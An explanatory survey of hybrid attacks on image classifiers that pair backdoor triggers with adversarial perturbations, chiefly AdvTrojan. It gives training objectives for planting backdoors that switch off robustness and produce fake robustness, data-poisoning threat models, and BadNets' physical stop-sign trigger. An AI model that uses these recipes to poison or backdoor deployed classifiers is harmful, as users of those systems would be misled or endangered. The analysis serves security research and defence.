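# Attacks that combine a backdoor trigger with adversarial perturbations to change a classifier's label

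## Backdoors, adversarial perturbations and the decision boundary

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of road sign. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An attacker can make a network give the wrong label in two well-studied ways. One is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the picture, computed so that the network mislabels it. The other is a backdoor (or trojan), hidden behaviour that the attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

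Researchers long studied backdoors and adversarial perturbations separately and paid little attention to how they interact, as Pang, Ji and colleagues observed in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019). An attacker can combine them by planting a backdoor and then perturbing the input as well. Almost all the evidence on such hybrid attacks comes from laboratory tests on image classifiers, many of them small. The tests often use MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird, dog and airplane.

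### Two ways across the boundary

An MNIST image is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, so it can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space. A neural network classifier computes a score for each class from these numbers and outputs the class with the highest score. Every point therefore has a label, and points with the same label form regions. The decision boundary is the surface between these regions, where the two highest scores tie.

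An attacker can put a picture of a 7 on the wrong side of the decision boundary by changing its pixels until it crosses, or by changing the network's weights until the boundary moves past it. Pang and colleagues treat these as two ways to achieve the same goal, each with its own drawback. Changing the pixels makes the picture look less like the original, while changing the weights risks altering the labels the model gives other pictures, which a user may notice when testing it.

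### Moving the input

Training relies on a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the input $x$ scores that disagree with its correct label $y$. A trainer adjusts $\theta$ to bring the loss down. An attacker who perturbs inputs leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts $x$ to push the loss up:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

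Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, usually the most that any one pixel may change. This version is untargeted, meaning the attacker accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label in advance, called the target class, and minimises the loss for that class instead.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained that a tiny perturbation budget can suffice because small changes add up across many pixels. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $m$, then changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. For the same $\varepsilon$ and $m$, a picture with ten times as many pixels gives ten times the shift. Random noise of the same size usually has little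 effect because its contributions cancel on average.

Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the trick to carry over. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies it in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates and moves every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and pixel values from 0 to 1, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the images are nearly pure black and white. Photographs can need a much smaller change. In one demonstration, a budget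 of 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to a photograph. That is about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

The weakness of FGSM is that it trusts the slope at the starting point, and the slope changes along the way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) makes the point that its designers built it for speed and did not try to find the smallest perturbation that works. Many small steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard many-step method, repeats one update:

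$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Each round computes the gradient at the current image and takes a step of size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods would rarely find.

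### Adversarial training

The usual defence is to train on perturbed inputs with their correct labels, which researchers call adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between the two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst perturbation of each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed image correctly. The perturbations allowed by the budget form a small box around each training image. The decision boundary must separate these boxes rather than just the original points, which requires a more convoluted surface. The same experiments showed that networks with too little capacity could fail outright and assign every image the same label.

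The results of adversarial training depend heavily on the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on an even mix of clean and FGSM images, which cut their network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets a network can learn just the narrow family of images that FGSM produces, and such networks had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD gave better results. Their CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images perturbed by a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Without adversarial training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. Mądry and colleagues, who reported these figures in 2017, called the CIFAR-10 robustness "still far from satisfactory". Researchers who developed the hybrid attacks took this kind of training as the defence to beat.

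The protection is also limited to the boxes around natural images. On MNIST, where the training budget was 0.3, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker's budget exceeded that value.

### Moving the boundary

The standard early demonstration of a backdoor is BadNets. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, took ordinary training images, stamped a trigger on copies of some of them, changed the labels of the copies, and trained on the lot. In symbols, with $t$ for the trigger and $y_t$ for the target class, the model's weights minimise

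$$\sum_{i} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \; + \; \sum_{j} L(\theta, x_j + t, y_t)$$

The first sum is over clean images and keeps the decision boundary where training without the backdoor would have put it. The second is over the stamped copies and bends the boundary in the part of the input space where the trigger's pixels are present. Clean test images lie outside that part, so ordinary testing does not reveal the change.

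In the MNIST version, the trigger could be a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They also tested photographs of American road signs, using a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs. When they put a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network mislabelled it with 95% confidence.

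Backdoors can also survive some retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, the network correctly labelled 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

The amount of poisoned data needed varies. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored models in *SoK* and found that trigger size mattered more than the poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned samples relative to the original training set. A low rate makes the backdoor harder to embed but easier to hide.

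The usual measure of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wanted (or any wrong label, if the attack is untargeted). Some papers exclude test images that already belong to the target class, and others include them. Including them can make the rate misleading, because on a balanced ten-class dataset a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% even if the trigger did nothing.

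A backdoor attack changes the input as well as the model, since someone has to add the trigger. Pang and colleagues therefore count ordinary backdoor attacks among those that change both, and regard the trigger as one perturbation shared by all inputs. This is a fair mathematical description, but it obscures a practical difference between triggers and adversarial patches. Some patches make a clean model misclassify almost any image, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) likens them to a "ghost" backdoor. The attacker has to compute such a patch from the model and accept the resulting pattern, but can choose any pattern for a trigger because the model is trained to respond to it. Triggers also usually succeed more often.

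Adding a bright trigger pixel to a dark background changes that pixel's value by most of its range, far more than a budget of 0.3 allows. The triggered image therefore lies outside the box that adversarial training covers, so a model can be robust around every natural image while nothing constrains its behaviour around triggered ones.

### What the attacker needs

An attacker who wants to use both methods must be able to influence training and to alter inputs when the model is in use. Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2021), in *A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, set out several ways to get the first kind of access:

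- **A shared model.** The attacker downloads a public pretrained model, modifies its weights slightly and publishes the result for others to use.
- **An insider.** A member of the team that trains the model, or of a firm to which the team outsources training, poisons it.
- **Federated learning.** Many parties train one model together, each on its own data, and a server combines their updates. An attacker who controls one participant, perhaps a phone with compromised software, controls its data and training settings and can alter the updates it sends. The attacker does not control how the server combines updates or what honest participants do.

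Poisoned training data alone can also be enough, and developers often collect training images from sources they cannot fully check. Liu and colleagues designed their attack to work this way, like a conventional backdoor.

These routes differ in whether the attacker ends up with the model's weights, which PGD needs to compute gradients for the perturbation. An attacker who published the model has a copy, and a federated participant downloads the current weights in every round. An attacker who only slipped images into a dataset doesn't have the weights, so they must use a substitute model to compute a perturbation, which may not transfer to the real one. The publisher is in a similar position if the user retrains the model before deploying it.

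A sticker can serve as a trigger in the physical world, as the stop sign showed, but a faint change to every pixel generally cannot be reproduced there. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that triggers built from adversarial perturbations work only in the digital domain. Hybrid attacks that spread a small perturbation over the whole image presumably share this limit. To carry out such an attack, the attacker needs to control the image file or alter the image between the camera and the classifier.

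Liu and colleagues and Pang and colleagues both call this threat model realistic, mainly because people reuse pretrained models from sources they cannot verify. That explains how an attacker could plant a backdoor, but not why they would also use a perturbation when triggers alone work so well. The perturbation helps conceal the backdoor, because defenders can search for a trigger that flips labels by itself.

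### Hybrid attacks and their near relatives

Attackers can combine a backdoor trigger with adversarial perturbations in three main ways. In AdvTrojan, which Liu and colleagues introduced, the trigger disables the model's resistance to perturbations, so the model errs only when both trigger and perturbation are present. In input-model co-optimisation (IMC), Pang and colleagues' framework, the attacker optimises the perturbed input and the poisoned model together. In a re-activation attack, the attacker adds a computed perturbation to the original trigger so that it works again after a defender has supposedly removed the backdoor.

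Other backdoor attacks also use adversarial methods, but only as design tools. The clearest example, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019), starts from a weakness of BadNets, whose poisoned images carry visibly wrong labels. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry hid 100 such images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. They trained a standard classifier on 1,024 clean images and ranked the whole training set by how poorly each label matched that classifier's predictions. About 20 of the planted images were among the 300 worst matches.

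Stamping the trigger only on images that truly belong to the target class fails because a model can recognise a bird by its ordinary features without learning the trigger. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes.

Tsipras and colleagues made the bird images harder for a classifier to recognise. They ran PGD on each chosen image against a separate model, stamped the trigger on the result and kept the correct label. A person still sees a bird, but the perturbed features mislead the network, so it relies on the trigger. With only 75 such images in the training set, the attack exceeded 50% success on half the classes. The training loss supports this explanation. The model fitted the poisoned images well when they carried the trigger, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training. Once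 the model is in use, the attacker only needs to stamp the trigger on an ordinary photograph and doesn't have to compute a perturbation.

*AdvDoor* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses a targeted universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger, a single faint pattern that pushes many different images towards the target class. An attacker finds the pattern by running an adversarial attack on a set of images in turn, refining it until it works on all of them. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of about 98%. Detectors caught around 37% of their poisoned models and under 29% of the poisoned data. When the trigger was an ordinary patch, detectors caught all of the models and more than 80% of the data.

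In AdvDoor, the adversarial perturbation added to the input at inference is itself the trigger. It is one fixed pattern, the same for every image, and it flips the label by itself. This is a reason not to call AdvDoor a hybrid, although one could reasonably do so because the input does carry an adversarial perturbation. AdvTrojan fails if either the trigger or the perturbation is missing, which changes what a defender can look for. IMC covers both cases. In its basic form the attacker perturbs particular inputs, but the framework also allows a fixed trigger that the attacker optimises along with the model, and the input then carries only that trigger.

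Current classifications draw the line somewhat differently. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks along five axes: the stage at which the attacker injects the backdoor, the type of trigger, whether poisoned images keep plausible labels, how the model encodes the backdoor internally, and the task under attack. On the first axis, the label-consistent attack falls under dataset poisoning. AdvTrojan falls under injection at inference, when the model is in use, alongside attacks in which a generator produces a different trigger for every image. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that AdvTrojan also requires a poisoned model, and they allow one attack to appear under several headings. But a defender who relied only on the inference heading might inspect just the incoming images and miss the part of the attack already in the model's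 weights.

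## How a trigger can switch off a model's robustness

In AdvTrojan, the trigger is meant to change only how the model responds to small perturbations, not the label it gives when there are none. Liu and colleagues wanted a model that resists perturbations like an adversarially trained one unless the trigger is present, when it becomes as vulnerable as a vanilla model (a classifier trained only on clean data, with no defence or backdoor). Someone who tests such a model without knowing the trigger will find it accurate and robust, which Liu and colleagues call "fake robustness".

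### The intended behaviour

In symbols, the infected model $C$ should satisfy

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} C_{\text{vanilla}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ C_{\text{robust}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{robust}}$ is an adversarially trained classifier. To attack, someone stamps the trigger on an image and then computes a perturbation for the stamped image. That gives four cases:

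| Input | The model should behave like | Intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | an adversarially trained model | correct |
| Trigger only | a vanilla model | correct |
| Perturbation only | an adversarially trained model | correct |
| Trigger and perturbation | a vanilla model | wrong |

Without the trigger, the infected model should ideally label perturbed images correctly, but it only has to do about as well as adversarially trained models, which still mislabel many of them.

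With AdvTrojan, the perturbation determines which wrong label the model outputs, whereas a BadNets attacker fixes that label during training. The AdvTrojan attacker can therefore accept any error, or compute a targeted perturbation at attack time to produce a particular class.

### The training objective

The direct approach is to write the four cases into the loss. Let $A_\theta(x)$ be the image that PGD produces from $x$ when it attacks the model with weights $\theta$, and let $t$ be the trigger. Three cases should have a low loss and the last a high one:

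$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, A_\theta(x), y) + L(\theta, x+t, y)$$

$$\max_\theta \; L(\theta, A_\theta(x+t), y)$$

The same weights have to achieve both goals. Liu and colleagues dropped this version as inefficient because the two are hard to balance. They don't explain further, but part of the difficulty comes from their use of cross-entropy loss. This loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct label. It cannot fall below zero, but it has no upper limit. Cutting $p$ from 1% to 0.01% adds 4.6 to the loss, and cutting it to 0.0001% adds another 4.6. If a trainer subtracted the second line from the first, the total could keep falling as the model became more confident in a few wrong answers, even while its accuracy on other images got worse.

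The replacement contains only terms to minimise. The attacker first trains a vanilla model $v$ and uses its outputs as the labels for every image that carries the trigger:

$$\begin{aligned} \min_\theta \;\; & L\big(\theta,\, x,\, y\big) \\ +\; & L\big(\theta,\, A_\theta(x),\, y\big) \\ +\; & L\big(\theta,\, x+t,\, v(x+t)\big) \\ +\; & L\big(\theta,\, A_v(x+t),\, v(A_v(x+t))\big) \end{aligned}$$

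The top line is ordinary training on clean images. The next is adversarial training against the current model.

The other two lines plant the backdoor. For an image with only the trigger, the new model learns to match the output of $v$. The trigger, a small square in the corner, rarely confuses a vanilla model, so this output is usually the correct label. In the bottom line, PGD starts from the triggered image and attacks $v$ rather than the new model. The resulting image usually fools $v$, and the new model learns to make the same mistake. This removes the problem of the unlimited loss, because the loss is at its minimum once the new model's output matches that of $v$.

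Each training step computes the four terms on a batch of images and adjusts the weights to reduce their sum. Liu and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothes in the same format. For CIFAR-10 they used a deeper network, a ResNet. The trigger was a small white square. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.2 for FMNIST, with 20 PGD steps each. For CIFAR-10 it was 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, with 7 steps.

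### Copying a vanilla model's mistakes

Knowledge distillation means training one classifier on the outputs of another, usually "soft labels" that give a score for every class instead of naming just one. People normally use it to pass on a good model's abilities, but Liu and colleagues use it to pass on a weakness and call the process vulnerability distillation.

Because the infected model imitates $v$ on triggered images, the attacker, who owns $v$, can use it to compute the perturbation without querying the deployed model. Perturbations made this way worked on the infected models, though somewhat less reliably than ones computed on those models directly.

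Other experiments suggest that a model's mistakes contain a lot of information about how it classifies. This could help explain why the attack works on new images, when the infected model could in principle memorise the wrong answers in its training set and remain robust elsewhere. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs (passes through the training set), reaching 63.1% accuracy on test images. He relabelled all 50,000 training images with the network's predictions and threw away every image whose new label was correct, leaving 18,768 mislabelled images. A fresh network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set, where guessing would give 10%.

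Wallace could even use pictures from a different task. He used a digit classifier to label FMNIST's pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled 8. A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then classified 91.04% of real MNIST digits correctly, so it had learned much of how the first network told digits apart.

AdvTrojan applies the same kind of transfer to part of the input space. The model learns to match $v$'s classifications on images with the trigger and to resist perturbations on images without it.

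### Robust and non-robust features

Liu and colleagues explain the two kinds of behaviour with a theory of what adversarial perturbations change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in it looks. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

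$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Standard training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, because any useful feature lowers the loss. Adversarial training discourages the model from relying on non-robust features.

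To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to push each CIFAR-10 training image towards the next class in the list, then gave it that class's label. Every new label looks wrong to a person, because the robust features still indicate the original class and only the perturbation matches the label. Yet a standard classifier trained on this dataset scored 43.7% on the ordinary test set with its correct labels. When they instead chose the wrong class at random for each training image, it scored 63.3%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify unperturbed photographs.

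Faint robust cues in the perturbed images may explain some of the 63.3%. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such cues explained at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in one version of the experiment with random classes. This objection is weaker for the 43.7%, because the robust features in that dataset consistently point to the wrong label.

Ilyas and colleagues likewise interpret Wallace's results as a transfer of features from one model to the next. If they are right, vulnerability distillation works because a model that learns to copy a vanilla model's outputs on triggered images also learns the non-robust features the vanilla model uses.

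Liu and colleagues then describe how a trigger could control those features. They simplify the network to two steps, from pixels to lower-level features $p_i$, and from these to higher-level features

$$q_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, p_i\Big)$$

Here $f$ is an activation function that turns negative totals into zero. Suppose that one lower-level feature, $p_k$, is 1 when the trigger is absent and 0 when it is present, and that it has a very large negative weight in every non-robust higher-level feature. Without the trigger, this weight makes the totals for the non-robust features negative, so they switch off and the model classifies with robust features alone. The trigger sets $p_k$ to 0, which removes the negative contribution and allows the non-robust features to influence the classification. They agree with the robust features on an unperturbed image, so the label stays correct, but they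 point to the wrong class on a perturbed image.

This argument shows that a network with suitable weights could behave as intended, but not that training finds those weights. The simplification also fits the LeNet models better than the CIFAR-10 network. The LeNet models turn negative totals into zero, but the CIFAR-10 network uses a "leaky" activation function that passes on a small fraction of each negative total, so its non-robust features would not switch off completely.

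### A worked example

Invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose that a classifier computes a score $s$ and is right when $s$ is positive and wrong when it is negative. It has one robust feature $r$ and 100 non-robust features $u_i$:

$$s = r + g \times 0.5 \times \sum_{i=1}^{100} u_i$$

The gate $g$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On a clean image, $r = 1$ and each $u_i = 0.05$. The perturbation lowers $r$ by 0.2 and each $u_i$ by 0.1.

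| Input | $r$ | Each $u_i$ | $g$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger only | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Perturbation only | 0.8 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Trigger and perturbation | 0.8 | −0.05 | 1 | 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.7 |

The score becomes negative only when the trigger and the perturbation are both present. The perturbation reverses the non-robust features with or without the trigger, but those features affect the score only when the trigger is present.

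The trigger on its own raises the score from 1 to 3.5, so the model becomes more confident in the correct label. This seems to conflict with one of Liu and colleagues' descriptions of the attack, in which the trigger moves the input close to the decision boundary and the perturbation then moves it across. Both can be true because an input can have a high score and still be close to the boundary. Suppose a perturbation of strength $a$ lowers $r$ by $2a$ and each $u_i$ by $a$. Without the trigger, the score is $1 - 2a$, which reaches zero at $a = 0.5$. With the trigger, it is $3.5 - 52a$, which reaches zero at about $a = 0.067$. The triggered image starts with a higher score, but its score falls 26 times as fast as $a$ increases, so a perturbation less than a seventh as strong reaches the boundary.

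The structure of the example comes from a theoretical model by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their model, one robust feature gives the correct label, for example, 95% of the time. Each of many weak features is mostly noise but has an average of $\eta$ in the direction of the correct label. Averaging enough weak features gives more than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who can shift each feature by $2\eta$ can change that average from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, and accuracy falls below 1%. They proved that, with these numbers, any classifier with 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy against such an attacker. A classifier for this data must trade one kind of accuracy for the other, whereas with AdvTrojan the trigger determines which kind the model has.

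### Measuring the shift in features

Liu and colleagues tested their account by measuring how the trigger changes a network's internal features. For each of MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained a vanilla model, an adversarially trained model and an infected one. They stamped the trigger on each of 128 random test images at intensities from 0 (no trigger) to 1 (full brightness) in steps of 0.2. At each intensity they recorded the feature vector, the list of numbers that the convolutional layers output just before the final classification.

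They compared each vector $b$ with the vector $a$ for the same image without the trigger, using the cosine distance:

$$d(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction, even if one is longer. It therefore measures changes in the relative importance of features, and increasing them all by the same factor doesn't affect it.

In the vanilla and adversarially trained models, the distance stayed small at every intensity, and the trigger's slight effect was spread almost evenly over the features. In the infected models, the distance grew with intensity, with a large increase at about 0.6 on MNIST and FMNIST and a sharp one from about 0.8 on CIFAR-10. The variation between images was low, so a few unusual images cannot explain the result. The trigger also strengthened a fairly small set of features. For one MNIST digit, a trigger at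 intensity 0.2 had no such effect, and the feature map looked like those of the uninfected models.

Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same at every intensity. The trigger therefore changes what the infected model computes on these images without changing how often it classifies them correctly, as the gate account requires. The trigger also makes the model less robust, and accuracy on perturbed images falls sharply when it is present.

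The claim that non-robust features switch on is less well supported than the claim that some features grow stronger. Liu and colleagues rely on their mathematical model to identify the strengthened features as the non-robust ones. A direct test would suppress those features in a triggered image and check whether the model regains its robustness. The comparison also lacks an ordinary backdoored model. Such a model has to respond strongly to its trigger to change the label, so its feature vectors would presumably shift too, and a large cosine distance may occur with any type of backdoor.

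The account also doesn't quite explain why accuracy stayed unchanged. If the trigger converted the infected model into a vanilla one, clean accuracy should rise on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training usually lowers it by several points, as it did for Mądry and colleagues. Either the accuracy gap between the models in this experiment was small, or the trigger only partly converts the model.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) also raises doubts about the underlying theory. Nakkiran altered PGD to find perturbations that fool one network but not a group of others trained for the same task. They fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard PGD. When he repeated the mislabelled-dataset experiment with these perturbations, the new model learned almost nothing useful, scoring 2.5% on the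 correct labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these bugs exist, and claim only that non-robust features account for part of the problem. AdvTrojan uses standard PGD, which tends to find such features, so the results limit the theory's scope more than they undermine its use here.

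The clean division into robust and non-robust features is more doubtful. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network could not suppress one kind without weakening the other, and the gate in the infected model would be a matter of degree.

Nakkiran also gives an example that suggests a different explanation. He trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. The network was robust after one epoch, but once it had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. In his view, the data had no fragile features to exploit, and the network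 became vulnerable because it bent its decision boundary around the mislabelled points. AdvTrojan's training set contains many pairs of nearly identical triggered images, one with the correct label and one with a wrong label. Fitting them forces the decision boundary to pass close to triggered images, whatever the features are. Liu and colleagues' measurements fit both this explanation and their own.

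### Whether poisoned data is enough

Liu and colleagues claim that an attacker can implement AdvTrojan "by only poisoning the training data", as with a conventional backdoor. This matters because slipping images into a dataset is much easier than taking control of someone's training. An attacker who controls the training can train the model with the full four-term loss, whether or not the claim is true.

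Half of the loss, the two terms with the trigger, depends only on the vanilla model, which doesn't change, so the attacker can compute those images and labels once and put them in a file. But the perturbations in the adversarial training term target the model as it learns. The weights change at every update, so the trainer has to compute new perturbations each time and can't rely on a fixed set of images. Tsipras and colleagues name this extra computation as the most obvious drawback of adversarial training. If the attacker supplies only data, the victim has to run the adversarial training. Liu and colleagues seem to assume this, since their diagram of the process shows the poisoned data going into a network under adversarial training. A victim who trains in the standard way gets a model that perturbations can fool with or without the trigger, so there is no robustness to switch off.

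Even a victim who uses adversarial training would not reproduce the four-term loss. That loss applies PGD to the current model only on images without the trigger, whereas the victim doesn't know which images are poisoned and would perturb them all. Suppose the training set contains a triggered 7 labelled 7 and its perturbed copy, labelled 9 because the vanilla model classifies it as a 9. The two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at each pixel. If the victim trains with the same budget, the box around each image contains the other, so the training requires both labels at the same points. No classifier can satisfy both requirements, and the conflict occurs exactly where the attacker wants the model to be vulnerable. The backdoor might survive in a weaker form, or the attacker might avoid the conflict with perturbations more than twice as large as the victim's budget, though these would be easier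 to see. Liu and colleagues' training procedure minimises the four-term loss as written, so its success doesn't show what would happen under a victim's ordinary adversarial training.

The labels are another obstacle, because the published attack uses the vanilla model's raw class scores as labels, while an ordinary classification dataset stores one class per image. A poisoner would have to keep only the top class. This would probably still work, since Wallace's networks learned from labels of that kind, but the copy might be less exact. The attack also needs a lot of poisoned data. Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% to 20% of the training examples, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Many would carry a visible white square and a label that a person could see was wrong.

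An attacker might try to build the robustness into the data instead, which Ilyas and colleagues showed is partly possible. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained model's internal features for it matched those for the original. They gave the new image the original's label. The new images contained mainly the features that the robust model used, and standard training on them produced a partly robust classifier. When perturbations were limited to a length of 0.5 (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes), this classifier labelled between 21.9% and 29.4% of perturbed test images correctly, depending on how the dataset was built. Standard training on the original images gave 0%, and adversarial training gave 70.9%. An attacker using this method would have to supply the clean part of the training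 set as well as the poisoned part, and the model would still fall well short of the robustness that is supposed to win the user's trust.

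## How often the trigger-and-perturbation attack succeeds

When an image carries both the trigger and a perturbation, AdvTrojan almost always produces a wrong label. In tests by Liu and colleagues, infected models for MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10 each labelled fewer than 3% of the attacked images correctly. Perturbations cause many errors even without a backdoor, so the backdoor doesn't account for all of these. The attack is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

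### Accuracy with and without a working trigger

The tests used the same networks, perturbation budgets and numbers of PGD steps as the training. Each step changed a pixel by 0.03 on MNIST, 0.02 on FMNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The steps add up to more than the budget on each dataset, so PGD could reach the limit and still change direction. The perturbations in these tests were untargeted.

The infected models labelled the following shares of test images correctly:

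| Test images | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.07% | 82.13% | 89.29% |
| Perturbed, trigger in a random place | 90.79% | 69.80% | 39.82% |
| Perturbed, trigger in the correct place | 1.27% | 2.49% | 0.27% |

The images in the middle row are the control. They also have a white square and a perturbation, but the square is in a random place, where the model has not learned to respond to it. A comparison with clean images alone could not separate errors caused by the perturbation, by the square covering part of the picture, and by the backdoor. The control images share the first two causes, so the gap between the last two rows measures the effect of the backdoor.

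That gap is about 90 percentage points on MNIST, 67 on FMNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. The backdoor adds least on CIFAR-10, even though the attack as a whole comes closest to 100% there. The infected CIFAR-10 model already mislabels about 60% of the control images, which leaves only about 40% for the backdoor to affect.

Liu and colleagues also say that the attack is not sensitive to the trigger's location. They presumably mean that the attacker can choose any location before training. If the trigger worked anywhere at test time, the control images would have activated the backdoor too.

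PGD is also unlikely to create a missing trigger by accident, at least on MNIST. The corner pixels are black, and a budget of 0.3 can brighten them to only 0.3 of full white. The infected model's measured features changed markedly only when the trigger had about 0.6 of its full brightness.

For an untargeted attack, the success rate is 100% minus the model's accuracy on the attacked images, or 98.7%, 97.5% and 99.7% on the three datasets. These rates include images that the model mislabels even without the attack, which matters most on FMNIST, where it mislabels about 18% of clean images. Excluding those images would change the FMNIST rate only slightly, because the attack causes the model to mislabel at least 97% of the images that it labels correctly when they are clean.

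Each published accuracy is a single number, with no indication of how much retraining the models would change it. Random variation is very unlikely to explain gaps of 40 to 90 points, but it could affect some of the smaller differences between attack conditions. Liu and colleagues give no separate figure for images with the trigger alone, reporting only that accuracy didn't change.

### What the attacker gains over a vanilla model

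Liu and colleagues confirmed on all three datasets that a perturbation fools a vanilla model without any trigger. An attacker who can perturb inputs therefore gains nothing from this backdoor if the victim would otherwise have used a vanilla model.

The backdoor helps the attacker when the victim wants a robust model. The infected models had almost the same accuracy as adversarially trained ones on both clean and perturbed images. Liu and colleagues point out that most users would also have no clean model of the same kind to compare theirs with.

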